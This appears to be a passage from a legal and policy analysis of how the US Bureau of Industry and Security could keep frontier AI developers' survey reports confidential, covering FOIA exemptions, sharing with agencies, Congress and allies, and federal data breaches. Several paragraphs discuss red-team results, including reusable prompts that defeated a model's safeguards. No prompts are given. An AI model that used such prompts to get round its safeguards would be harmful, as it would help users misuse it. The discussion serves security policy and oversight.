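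BIS could have relied on this ruling's general approach, but some of the facts differed. Congress kept renewing the Defense Production Act, which suggests that it did not want old survey answers to become public during the lapse in October 2025. But no executive order seems to have kept section 705(d) in force during that lapse, and the emergency powers law, which concerns property with a foreign interest, fits poorly with a survey of American companies. The developers had one advantage over the exporters, because they had submitted their answers while the secrecy rule was in force. In *Kreps* the court left open what it called the "thorny" question of whether such material loses its exemption when the statute lapses. *Wisconsin Project* did not strictly decide it either, because the exporters had filed during a lapse.

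BIS could have answered a request after the Act returned on 12 November 2025. The Department of Justice guide cites several rulings that let agencies apply a new or revived secrecy statute to requests already under way. But a district court held in *Hunt v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979) that a qualifying statute must be in force when the requester files. *Wisconsin Project* applies only to a statute that would meet Exemption 3's tests when in force, so the lapse is irrelevant if section 705(d) is too broad to qualify.

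### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person and that is privileged or confidential. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* made the exemption much easier to use.

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each food store took in from food stamps. The department first relied on Exemption 3. An appeals court accepted that the secrecy statute qualified but held that it did not cover these figures, so the department turned to Exemption 4. At the time, courts generally asked whether releasing information that companies had been required to provide would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential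 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

Developers that answered BIS would have met this standard for most of their answers. They do not usually publish how they guard model weights or what they plan to train, and BIS's regulations had promised them confidentiality. That promise could thus have protected a report under Exemption 4 even if section 705(d) had not protected it under Exemption 3.

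The information must also be commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the D.C. Circuit considered records that could identify companies supplying drugs for federal executions. It held that information is not commercial merely because its release could hurt a company's business. The information itself must serve a commercial function or be commercial in nature. A training budget plainly qualifies. A test result showing that a model gave dangerous advice might not, although a developer could argue that it uses such tests to decide whether a product is ready to sell.

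In 2016, Congress further limited withholding to cases where the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or where the law prohibits disclosure. This foreseeable-harm test does not apply to Exemption 3, which gives the government another reason to prefer that exemption. For Exemption 4, a district court in Washington held in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* (2019) that the agency must explain how release would do genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests. Copying the same sentence about "competitive sensitivity" onto every page would not meet that requirement.

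BIS might have avoided that work by arguing that section 705(d) or the Trade Secrets Act prohibited disclosure. This argument could succeed even if neither law qualifies under Exemption 3, because *Kreps* left the secrecy clause in force wherever FOIA does not compel release, and Exemption 4 would already have meant that FOIA did not compel it. The argument is untested, though, so a prudent officer would have written down the harm anyway.

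### Classified reports

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, requires an authorized official to determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and to be able to describe the damage, so commercial value alone is not enough. The information must also belong to a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, and the government must own or control it.

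A report became classified only if someone classified it, even if it mentioned bioweapons or came from a mandatory survey. If nobody had done so before the journalist's request arrived, the department could still have classified it, but only document by document, with the personal participation or under the direction of a very senior official. BIS does hold classified records, and the Department of Commerce counts three uses of Exemption 1 and three of Exemption 4 by the bureau in fiscal 2024.

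If testers had drawn real nuclear weapon design information out of a model, the Atomic Energy Act might have made that part of the report secret without any decision to classify it. Courts already accept the Act as grounds for withholding records under Exemption 3.

### Five items in one report

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and it must show where it has made cuts and which exemption it relies on. If section 705(d) qualified, Larkspur's answers would all have been exempt and the officer would have had little to separate. The task would have been harder if section 705(d) did not qualify and the officer had to go through the report with only Exemptions 4 and 1.

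Even a refusal to release a report can reveal that it exists. If the officer had replied that BIS was withholding 40 pages, the journalist would have learned that Larkspur had answered the survey. An agency can sometimes avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that it has any records, but it must show that their existence is itself exempt from disclosure. The Commerce Department's October 2024 announcement named no developers, so it did not reveal whether Larkspur had answered. If Larkspur had already advertised a forthcoming frontier model, confirming its reply would have revealed little more, and BIS should have confirmed it. If Larkspur had been working in secret, confirming its reply would have revealed its plans, and a refusal to confirm or deny would have been easier to defend.

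Whether BIS could have withheld the company's name would have depended on the previous item, since the journalist had already supplied the name. The name matters more when someone asks for all the reports at once. After the ruling on execution drugs, BIS could not have assumed that a list of names was commercial information. It would have had to explain what each name revealed about the company's business. A list of the companies to which BIS had sent the survey would have been even harder to withhold under Exemption 4, since BIS had drawn it up itself.

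Suppose Larkspur reported a planned training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. A rival that knew Larkspur's cluster could sustain 4 × 10^19 operations per second in practice could calculate that the run would take five million seconds, or about 58 days. Adding that to a likely start date would give the rival a rough launch schedule. Revealing that schedule is the kind of specific business harm that the foreseeable-harm test requires, so the officer could have withheld the figure. The case for withholding it would have weakened once Larkspur released the model, and it would have disappeared if the company had published the figure itself.

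Exemption 4 would almost certainly have covered the weight-security measures, because companies keep them private and publishing them would put the main commercial asset at risk. The officer could have released BIS's own questions with the answers blacked out, unless a question repeated something Larkspur had said earlier. The officer would also have had to release statements from the company's public security policy if they could be separated from the rest.

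BIS would have had to consider different parts of the red-team results separately. If Larkspur had published a summary of its tests when it released its previous model, it could not have claimed that the same summary was confidential in BIS's files. There would have been more reason to withhold the prompts that had defeated its safeguards, since anyone who obtained them could have tried them. If they yielded instructions for a pathogen, Exemption 1 might have applied, provided that an official had classified them. The hardest part to decide would have been an unpublished finding that the model had failed a test, with no details of how. Larkspur would have said that product testing is commercial and that the news would drive away customers. The journalist would have replied that harm to a company's reputation does not make a safety finding commercial. BIS would probably have withheld the finding,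 and a court might have agreed after examining how Larkspur used the test in its business. The outcome is much less certain than for the security plan.

### Appeal and lawsuit

The journalist would have had at least 90 days to appeal to the department's lawyers, who have 20 working days to decide under FOIA. The Department of Commerce reports that in fiscal 2024 the office that handles most of its bureaus' appeals took a median of 388 days to process one. It closed 21 appeals that year and had 257 waiting at the end. Of the 21, it fully upheld the bureau's decision in 12, reversed part of the decision in one, and closed the other eight for reasons such as withdrawal. At the median speed, an appeal filed on 1 August 2024 would have been answered in late August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the order behind the survey.

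BIS was slowing down too. It began the year with 25 requests pending and ended it with 83, even though it closed 208.

Once an agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue in federal court, where the judge does not defer to the agency's view of whether the exemptions apply. In such a suit, BIS would have had to file an index describing each record or passage it withheld and giving the reason, and the judge could have read the withheld pages in private. For classified information withheld under Exemption 1, judges usually give great weight to an official's account of the damage that release could do.

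Larkspur could have asked to join the case, and would have been wise to, because BIS might have stopped defending its secrets. When the *Argus Leader* won its case in the trial court, the Department of Agriculture did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court, where it won.

### The public interest, and the requests of August 2026

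None of these three exemptions allows a court to order release just because the public would benefit. Courts weigh the public interest under Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy, but not under Exemption 4, which covers business secrets, or Exemption 1, which covers classified records. The public interest also affects whether the requester has to pay fees and can help show that a request is urgent.

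The case for disclosure is still serious. People outside the company would have borne much of the harm if a model had helped someone make a weapon. With the reports, outside researchers could have compared what a developer told the government with what it told its customers, and seen whether BIS had reacted to a bad result. But publication could have given security plans to thieves and working attacks to anyone who wanted them. It could also have made the reports less informative. Companies had to answer the survey, but a lawyer who expected the answers to become public would have kept them as short as the law allowed.

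These arguments mostly apply to different records. Publishing a security plan would do a lot of damage and tell the public little that it could act on. Records of BIS's own conduct, such as how many companies it surveyed, what it asked and how often it followed up, would show whether the system worked and be almost useless to a thief. Congress wrote FOIA mainly to expose what agencies do, and a requester with limited time would have done better to ask for those records than for the reports.

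Protect Democracy took roughly that approach in its requests of 7 August 2026 to BIS, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and others. It asked for the text of the new voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and for records showing which companies had joined, been invited or been considered and what legal authority the government was relying on. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities that the White House and three departments launched in July, and for the terms on which companies took part. It did not ask for any company's safety tests. The group argued that the public could not tell whether officials were treating AI companies fairly while the criteria and the participants were secret. It asked for faster processing, arguing that the government was already deciding which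 models companies could release and who could use them.

The exemptions that protect a developer's report would protect much less of the framework. The government wrote the framework, so Exemption 4 covers only text that repeats a company's information. Section 705(d) does not apply to a voluntary program. Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice, could cover drafts and some lawyers' memos, but it does not normally cover a final policy that an agency has put into effect. Unless officials had classified the participants' names, those names would raise the same dispute as the names of the drug suppliers.

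BIS had ten calendar days to decide whether to speed up the request. If it received the request on the day Protect Democracy dated it, the ordinary deadline for an answer was 4 September. It is unclear whether BIS met either deadline or has released any of the records.

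## Who else could see a report

A report could have reached many people outside BIS even if the bureau had withheld it from every journalist who asked. Defense planners, intelligence analysts, a Senate committee, a rival's lawyers and a foreign testing institute all had reasons to want one. Section 705(d) does not specify which of them could have received one.

The 2023 order did little to clarify who else could see the reports. It required model developers to provide their information to "the Federal Government", while a neighboring provision required cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs specifically to the Secretary of Commerce. The difference suggests that the drafters expected other departments to read the developers' reports. But an executive order cannot permit what a statute forbids, and this one gave no other department a right of access. The departments of State,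 Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence had a formal role only in setting the technical thresholds.

### Other federal agencies

The general rule on transfers between agencies is 44 U.S.C. 3510, *Cooperation of agencies in making information available*, part of the law that governs federal paperwork. It allows an agency to give another agency information it has collected if "the disclosure is not inconsistent with applicable law", and allows the White House budget director to order a transfer on the same condition. For a developer's report, the applicable law includes section 705(d), so the legality of a transfer depends on whether "disclosed" in that section covers sharing within the government.

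A cautious lawyer would have said that giving a report to another federal agency counts as a disclosure under section 705(d). Section 3510 describes such a transfer as a disclosure, and section 705(d) has no exception for federal recipients.

One argument for sharing reports is that BIS collects them only as the President's delegate. According to the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2022), the codified text of the Act, section 705 entitles the President to obtain information. On this view, an official who passes a report to another department working on national defense is moving it between two parts of the President's staff. The Act also requires an assurance, before anyone uses the power, that no federal agency already has adequate data. That requirement makes most sense if agencies can see each other's data. Otherwise the Defense Department might be unable either to read BIS's survey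 or to justify one of its own.

A paragraph that Congress added to the same subsection in 1953 and removed in 1992 supports both readings. It barred officials from disclosing information held by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run price controls during the Korean War, "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. This could mean that Congress knew how to forbid sharing between agencies and did not do so for ordinary survey answers, or equally that it understood "disclosed" to include telling another agency. On the second reading, the missing exceptions in the surviving text would be significant.

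The permissive reading seems better when the recipient needs the report for national defense work. The earlier Executive Order 13603 told the Commerce Department to analyze industries in cooperation with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and other agencies. BIS's additive-manufacturing survey with the Department of War is one example. The partner agency in such work might receive only the finished study, not each company's answers, but a rule that barred it from seeing any answers would make the cooperation awkward.

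The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security had the clearest need to see the reports. The 2023 order required Energy to build tools for testing whether models produce nuclear, biological and chemical threats, while Homeland Security had to assess how AI could help people make such weapons. A developer's red-team results would have helped both. They did not need the report on how the company guarded its weights for most of this work, so BIS could have sent the test results alone.

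Executive Order 12333 also limited intelligence agencies' access. It generally treats an American company as a "United States person" and restricts what the agencies may collect, keep and pass on about it. An analyst who wanted to know whether foreign spies were targeting a developer could probably have justified receiving its security plan, but one who was only curious about the company's next model would have found it harder to justify receiving information about it.

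Sharing reports with AISI, the government's model-testing body, was the easiest to justify because AISI was part of the Commerce Department. The order had given the reporting task to the Secretary of Commerce, who supervised both BIS and AISI's parent agency, NIST. Section 705(d) has no explicit exception for sharing within a department either, but barring the Secretary's own technical staff from seeing a report would have defeated much of the purpose of collecting it.

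### Whether secrecy traveled with the report

When one agency shares information with another, section 3510 makes the receiving agency's staff subject to the same secrecy laws and penalties as the first agency's staff. The receiving staff must also obey the secrecy laws that would have applied if their own agency had collected the information. An Energy Department scientist who leaked a developer's test results would therefore have risked the same prosecution as a BIS employee. Section 705(d) alone would probably have had the same result, since its penalty applies to "any person".

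Section 3510 may not have covered every part of a report. It applies to a "collection of information", which the paperwork law generally defines as identical questions or reporting duties for ten or more people or companies. The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly rule could fit that definition, especially because regulations presume that a question addressed to a whole industry reaches at least ten. A follow-up question that BIS wrote for one developer fits less well. For answers to such questions, BIS would have had to rely on section 705(d) and the Trade Secrets Act.

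Neither law required BIS to record who had received a copy or to make the recipient return it. Each agency that held a copy could also have received a FOIA request for it. The same exemptions would have applied, but a records officer at the Energy Department might not have known what BIS had promised. A short cover sheet stating the source, the legal restriction and whom to consult before any release would have prevented most mistaken disclosures.

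### Congress

A congressional committee could have asked for the reports to check whether BIS was doing its job, or because a member suspected that a model was dangerous. Section 705(d) has no exception for Congress.

The same omission in the old export law led to a confrontation in 1975, when a House subcommittee wanted companies' boycott reports, the kind of record later at issue in *Kreps*. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to supply them, citing the law's secrecy clause, and the Attorney General supported him. After the subcommittee voted to hold Morton in contempt, he handed over the reports on the understanding that members would keep them confidential. No court ruled on the dispute, but the episode suggests that a determined committee would eventually have obtained a developer's report.

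Some case law would also have supported the committee. In *Ashland Oil v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let the commission give a House subcommittee a company's confidential gas reserve figures, despite a statute against making trade secrets public. BIS could have answered that section 705(d) forbids disclosure as well as publication. An individual member without a committee's backing would have had a much weaker claim.

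The criminal penalty would have offered limited protection once Congress had a report. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for their legislative acts, so a senator who read a security plan aloud at a hearing could not have been charged. In practice, BIS could have protected a report by negotiating with Congress over access, for example by offering a briefing or letting cleared staff read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

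### Courts and private litigants

If someone injured in a cyberattack had sued a developer, they could have demanded the company's report to BIS on its model's hacking abilities. They could have sought it from the government or the company during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

Statutes that keep government records secret do not always block discovery, and courts look closely at their wording. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court found that census law does block discovery, after Denver sought address lists to challenge its population count. The census provision in the U.S. Code, *Information as confidential; exception*, bars officials from using answers for anything except statistics and from publishing data that would identify a respondent. It also restricts who may examine the answers. Section 705(d) contains only the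 general ban on publication and disclosure.

Reading that ban as absolute would cause problems for the government too. The Act makes it a crime to willfully refuse to answer a survey, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page explains how the government can ask a court to enforce a subpoena for the answers. If a company had sent a plainly incomplete answer, prosecutors might have needed to show it to a judge. A court would probably have allowed this, under seal, because otherwise the secrecy rule would have shielded the offense from prosecution.

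A private plaintiff would have had less reason to fight BIS for the report, because the developer kept its own copy and the test files behind it. The plaintiff could have obtained both through ordinary discovery, subject to a protective order limiting who could read them. Section 705(d) does not shield a company's underlying records from discovery just because the company also described them to the government.

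### Contractors and officials who changed jobs

BIS might have needed outside specialists to interpret a report. Section 710 of the Act lets the government employ experts, consultants and organizations of them, and use unpaid people of "outstanding experience and ability". These powers suggest that Congress expected outsiders to help administer the Act, and some of that work would be pointless unless they could read survey answers. But section 710 does not expressly authorize showing them confidential information, so BIS should have given them only what their task required and had them promise secrecy in writing. BIS would also have struggled to hire paid consultants under the Act's own terms, which still cap their rate at $50 a day.

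Conflict of interest was the more serious difficulty, because in 2024 many of the people best able to assess a frontier model worked for a company that was building one. The Act requires the government to publish the name of an unpaid appointee's private employer, and the appointee must disclose personal finances to the agency. Until 2009 the Act also directed agencies to avoid conflicts between these appointees' public duties and private interests as far as possible. Congress deleted that instruction, but the same amendments removed powers to exempt appointees and consultants from general conflict-of-interest laws. An appointee employed by one developer would still have been a poor choice to read another's report.

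A BIS official who left for a rival developer posed a similar risk. Section 710(f), the ban on commodity speculation, would not have stopped the move. Section 705(d) would still have bound the former official, and telling the new employer that a competitor planned a large training run in March would have been a disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act would have helped less because it is aimed at current federal personnel.

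Stopping the former official from using the information without disclosing it would have been harder. Someone who knew that a rival's security method had failed could steer a new employer away from it without explaining why. If the information was a trade secret, the company that reported it might have sued, since trade secret law can cover use as well as disclosure, but it would have had to discover and prove the use. BIS could have reduced the risk by limiting how many employees read each report and recording who they were.

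### Allied governments

Britain had its own AI testing institute in 2024, and its staff could have compared a developer's red-team results with their own. Section 3510 would not have helped BIS share those results with the institute, because it covers only transfers between US agencies. A foreign government is also outside the President's chain of command, so the best argument for sharing between US agencies does not apply.

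BIS would therefore have needed a national defense determination from the Under Secretary. An urgent warning about a stolen model could have met that test, but routine scientific cooperation probably could not. Even after a lawful transfer, US prosecutors would have had difficulty enforcing section 705(d) against a foreign official in London.

It was simpler to ask the developer to send its results directly to the ally. The developer could choose what to include and agree its own confidentiality terms, and BIS would not have had to disclose anything.

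### How other secrecy laws deal with sharing

Congress has been more specific in other laws. The table compares section 705(d) with the laws on foreign-investment review, export licensing and information collected under the chemical weapons treaty. It leaves out the outbound-investment law, 50 U.S.C. 4588.

| Law | Recipients or uses it names | Broader release |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705(d), 50 U.S.C. 4555(d) | None | If secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense |
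| Foreign-investment review, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c) | Congress; court and administrative proceedings; domestic government bodies; governments of allies and partners; third parties if the filers consent | No general national-interest exception |
| Export licensing, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Congressional committees; the Government Accountability Office; agencies that enforce export controls | If the Commerce Secretary finds release in the national interest |
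| Chemical weapons treaty, 22 U.S.C. 6744 | The treaty's Technical Secretariat; Congress; enforcement actions | In the national interest |

The foreign-investment law is the most useful model because it is part of the Defense Production Act and attaches conditions to its exceptions. The chair of the foreign-investment committee must authorize sharing with other government bodies and allies, and may do so only as far as national security requires. Members of Congress and their staff face the same disclosure limits as the executive branch. A congressional committee can receive proprietary information that identifies a company only if the committee promises confidentiality or the company consents in writing.

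A strict reader of section 705(d) could argue that Congress listed exceptions in these laws because a secrecy rule has no exceptions unless the law states them. The chemical weapons provision fits that view, since its headings in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* list each exception separately. Others could respond that section 705(d) dates from 1950 and later Congresses just wrote in more detail. That is plausible for sharing inside the executive branch, because other parts of the Act also support such sharing. It is much less convincing for sharing with allies, since nothing else in section 705 suggests that they may see survey answers.

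### Using a report against the company that filed it

An antitrust investigator might have wanted to know which companies shared a computing cluster. A consumer-protection lawyer might have compared a developer's public safety claims with its red-team results. If Larkspur, the invented developer, had advertised that its model refused all requests for help with malware but reported to BIS that the model often complied, the report would have been good evidence of deceptive advertising.

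The 2023 order gave companies some reason to worry that their reports might reach antitrust and consumer-protection enforcers. Its general principles included stopping unlawful collusion, addressing dominant firms' use of computing power to disadvantage competitors, and enforcing consumer-protection law. However, the order did not instruct BIS to pass reports to enforcers, and its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

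BIS could not properly have designed a survey for an antitrust case. Section 705 lets the government demand information to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act, and BIS's regulations require each survey to have a purpose consistent with that Act. These rules limit why BIS may collect information but, unlike census law, do not clearly forbid using it for another purpose later.

The Act offers a company little immunity. Section 707 protects a company from its customers' claims over answering a survey, but it does not excuse misconduct that the answer reveals. Under section 708, the Act gives no immunity from antitrust law, apart from a defense for certain approved voluntary agreements. Until 1970, section 705 also gave immunity to individuals forced to testify after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. A corporation has no such privilege, so Larkspur could not have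 refused to answer on that ground.

Section 705(d) would still have made it hard for an enforcer to use the report openly. The Federal Trade Commission is not a defense agency, so the argument for giving it a copy was weak. Filing that copy in court would have required a further disclosure. But an enforcer that suspected deception could have used its own powers to demand the test results from Larkspur.

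In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's file copies of its census reports, holding that census secrecy bound the government but did not protect copies the company had kept. Congress then changed census law to protect such copies. It has added no such protection to section 705(d), so a developer's file copy of its survey answer would have been open to an ordinary subpoena.

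BIS's promise that survey answers will not affect government funding would have reassured a developer seeking a federal grant. But the promise does not cover investigations, fines or export controls, and BIS itself enforces export controls. The promise appears on a general page, and the 2024 AI questionnaire may not have repeated it. A company's lawyer would have had good reason to assume that an accurate answer about a dangerous model could lead to an investigation, and to review every sentence with that in mind.

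## Keeping reports from leaking or being stolen

Section 705(d) made it a crime for an official to willfully leak a developer's report, which could deter leaks but would hardly have deterred a foreign intelligence service from stealing one. To prevent theft, BIS needed secure ways to receive, store and read the reports, most of which its September 2024 proposal did not specify.

### What a thief would gain

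Some parts of a report, such as the plans for Larkspur's next training run, would mainly have interested competitors. A rival could have used the plans to time its own launch or bid for the same chips, but they would have been much less useful once Larkspur released the model. Foreign governments might also have wanted the report's figures, to judge how quickly American developers were advancing.

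Leaking the description of how Larkspur guarded its model weights would have been more dangerous. Intruders have to find out where the valuable files are and what protects them, and the report could have saved them much of that work. Larkspur could have needed months to redesign its access controls or move the weights, whereas it could have changed a stolen password in minutes. Anyone who copied the weights could have run the model without Larkspur's permission and trained away its safeguards.

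The order required reporting of the location of large computing clusters, but it did not require developers to say where they kept model weights. A big data center is hard to hide, so its address alone would have revealed little. Knowing which cluster held the weights of an unreleased model would have helped a thief much more, and an ordinary follow-up question from BIS could have added that information to the government's records.

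Red-team results also varied in how useful they would have been to thieves. A finding that a model gave real help with a biological weapon would have shown them which model was worth stealing. A record of the prompts that defeated its safeguards would have let them misuse the public version without stealing the model, and such prompts sometimes work on other companies' models too. If the model had failed every dangerous task, thieves would have learned almost nothing useful.

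In its comment on the proposed rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit, proposed sorting the information into three tiers by sensitivity. The highest tier covered the location of model weights, cybersecurity details and "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished methods for training more capable models. The middle tier covered test results, which could be shared with AISI and other trusted partners but not with the public, and the lowest covered general low-risk information. This was more useful than BIS's existing rule, which protected every survey answer equally. But test results did not all belong in one tier, because prompts that still worked against a public model needed as much protection as the security plan.

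BIS would also have held reports from up to 15 companies. A thief who broke into BIS could have compared the developers and picked one with a dangerous model and weak defenses, which would not have been possible with reports stolen from a single developer.

Some of the extra questions outside groups proposed would have made BIS's files even more attractive to spies. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested a checklist of security measures "adopted or not adopted" at each of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. MIRI wanted companies to describe recent break-in attempts, report which staff could reach the computing hardware, and give details of employees who had recently left after handling sensitive information. A regulator would have good reasons to ask all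 of this, but a spy could have used the checklist to find missing defenses and the personnel details to find people to bribe or deceive.

### How BIS planned to receive the reports

In the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. General federal information-security law applied, but the proposal set no standards of its own for encryption, access or deletion, and it did not commit BIS to telling a company about a breach.

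The rule specified only one channel, email. Companies would have sent their quarterly notifications, and any statement that they had nothing to report, to a single departmental address. BIS was to prescribe the "form and manner" of the detailed answers that followed, so it could have required a secure portal for the most sensitive material without changing the rule. But the notification would still have gone by email, and it could have revealed a large training run up to six months before it began.

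If BIS found a company's response incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit it. BIS could also have asked clarifying questions, which the company would have had seven days to answer. Each round would have produced more messages and probably more copies.

Those short deadlines would also have helped an impostor. Someone who had broken into the BIS mailbox could have read Larkspur's notification and sent the company a convincing request for more detail about its security. Larkspur's staff would have expected such questions and known the law required a quick reply. They could have protected themselves by calling a known BIS official before answering, and BIS could have made that call standard.

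### What commenters asked for

Business groups wanted stronger protection than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS to keep the reports secure, confidential and exempt from FOIA, but didn't suggest how. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule, provide a safer way to submit answers and limit what it collected. It also wanted an explicit FOIA exemption, which BIS could not have created by regulation.

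Publishing the protocols in full would have reassured companies but also helped attackers. BIS could instead have published commitments that companies could hold it to, without revealing details such as a diagram of its network. These commitments could have included how many employees could open a report, when BIS would delete it and how soon BIS would disclose a breach.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), gave the most detailed objection to email. It warned against encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, because an intruder with access to the inbox can find both. It suggested a portal like the one through which software makers certify their security practices to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). BIS would have kept the information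 in an isolated system with tight controls on who could open it and on copying it out.

METR thought BIS could make email safe enough with end-to-end encryption. BIS would have published a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and kept the private key needed to decrypt it. An intruder in the mailbox could not have read the text of the messages, provided BIS stored the private key somewhere else. Common email encryption methods usually leave the sender, date and subject line visible, so the intruder could still have learned that Larkspur was corresponding with BIS. But companies with nothing to report would have used the same address, so the sender's name alone would not have proved that a large training run was coming.

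METR also asked for strict access controls, secure hardware and software, automatic defenses against phishing, and guidelines for sharing information inside and outside BIS. Those guidelines would have mattered as much as encryption, because a well-protected report becomes easier to steal once an official forwards it to a less careful office.

Other research groups were more concerned about making the reports useful. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended criteria for passing safety-critical information to other bodies. For instance, BIS could have tagged related reports and shared them with particular recipients for a limited time. Temporary access is safer than emailing copies, but each recipient still adds people and computers that an attacker can target.

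Palisade Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, wanted AI company employees to be able to report safety concerns, anonymously if possible, to the same BIS email address that companies used. Using the same address would have been a mistake, because an intruder might have been able to identify the writer from details that only a few employees knew, and then expose or blackmail them. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) also proposed a confidential channel for workers and a registry to track large groups of chips.

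The commenters disagreed more about how much information BIS should hold than about encryption. SIIA and CCIA wanted it to collect only essential information. MIRI warned against using the information's sensitivity as an excuse for insufficient reporting. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends partly on how well federal agencies protect what they collect.

### Three break-ins at federal agencies

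In May and June 2023, hackers got into the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the hackers to China. They compromised the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people around the world, some for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

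The hackers got in without passwords by forging the digital tokens that Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, uses to confirm that a user has logged in. They forged the tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had issued in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Because of another flaw in Microsoft's system, they could use the key to open almost any Exchange Online account. The State Department noticed the intrusion first because it had paid for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual activity. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed failures at Microsoft.

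This case is the best evidence against the email plan because it involved the same department and also involved email. If BIS's reporting address had existed then and used the same service, the stolen key could have opened that mailbox too. METR's encryption would have kept the reports' contents secret as long as the private key was stored elsewhere, but a password sent in a separate email would have been in the same mailbox as the report. The board's report is dated 20 March 2024, less than six months before BIS proposed notification by email.

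CISA discovered another intrusion on 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued its AI survey. The target was CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website through which chemical facilities reported their stocks, weaknesses and defenses. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the attacker installed a web shell, a program for running commands remotely, on a network device made by Ivanti and used it several times over two days.

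CISA found no evidence that the attacker took any data or got beyond the device. It had encrypted the information and kept the keys where that type of access could not reach them. It still warned that the attacker might have accessed security plans, vulnerability assessments and the personal details of people whom facilities had submitted for terrorism checks. BeyondMachines' *CISA reports a breach of their Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reported that over 100,000 people were potentially affected. News of the incident first appeared in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, but the notification letter from CISA (2024) is dated 20 June, almost five months after the discovery.

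The chemical files are the closest match to a collection of AI reports because a facility's security plan listed barriers, alarms and cybersecurity controls, much as a developer's report would have described the protection around its model weights. The breach shows that a portal alone does not keep such files secure. By CISA's account, encryption and separation from the rest of the network did more to protect the data than having companies submit it through a portal instead of by email.

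CISA also still held information from a program that had lost its legal force. The duty to submit the assessments had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. The AI survey answers were in a similar position after January 2025. The reporting program had ended, but any copies BIS kept were still worth stealing.

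The third break-in was at the Treasury Department. In December 2024 Treasury told the Senate Banking Committee that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had obtained a key belonging to BeyondTrust, which supplied Treasury's remote technical support service. The hackers used the key to reach some employees' workstations and unclassified documents. In January 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed US officials, that the hackers had also breached the office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks.

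That office holds confidential business information under another part of the Defense Production Act, so its legal position resembles that of BIS. It is unclear from the press report alone which companies' filings the hackers saw, if any. But their method would also have worked against a well-protected database, because an analyst has to decrypt a report to read it, and an intruder who controls the analyst's computer may be able to read it at the same time.

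None of these intruders is known to have taken an AI developer's report, and three cases are too few to estimate the chance of another theft. But they show that foreign hackers could reach senior officials and sensitive business records through weaknesses in products the agencies had bought. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that the new voluntary scheme for reviewing models could create a similar target by concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems.

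### What stronger security would have cost

A secure portal would have been the least disruptive improvement. BIS could have let companies upload answers but not browse the stored files, required staff to read the answers inside an isolated system, and set up alerts for unusual access, as the State Department had done with its mailboxes. The main drawback is that analysts could not have copied test results into another program or forwarded them to AISI, but BIS could have given AISI's testers their own accounts and put approved analysis software inside the system.

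BIS would have had few enough respondents to take stronger precautions. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would have sent 60 notifications a year, plus their answers and corrections. BIS could have asked companies to deliver the most sensitive answers on encrypted drives and had staff read them on a computer with no network connection. Attackers using the methods from the three break-ins could not have reached that computer. An employee could still have leaked what they read, and an expert in another city would have had to travel to read the answers.

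Classification would have brought stricter storage and background checks, but only people with security clearances and a need to know could have read the reports. That might have excluded some of AISI's testers, and Larkspur's engineers might have been unable to read BIS's questions about their own work unless they had clearances too. Classifying BIS's copy also would not have secured the original test files on Larkspur's computers. Classification would have made sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but less sense for an ordinary training schedule, even where the rules allowed classifying one.

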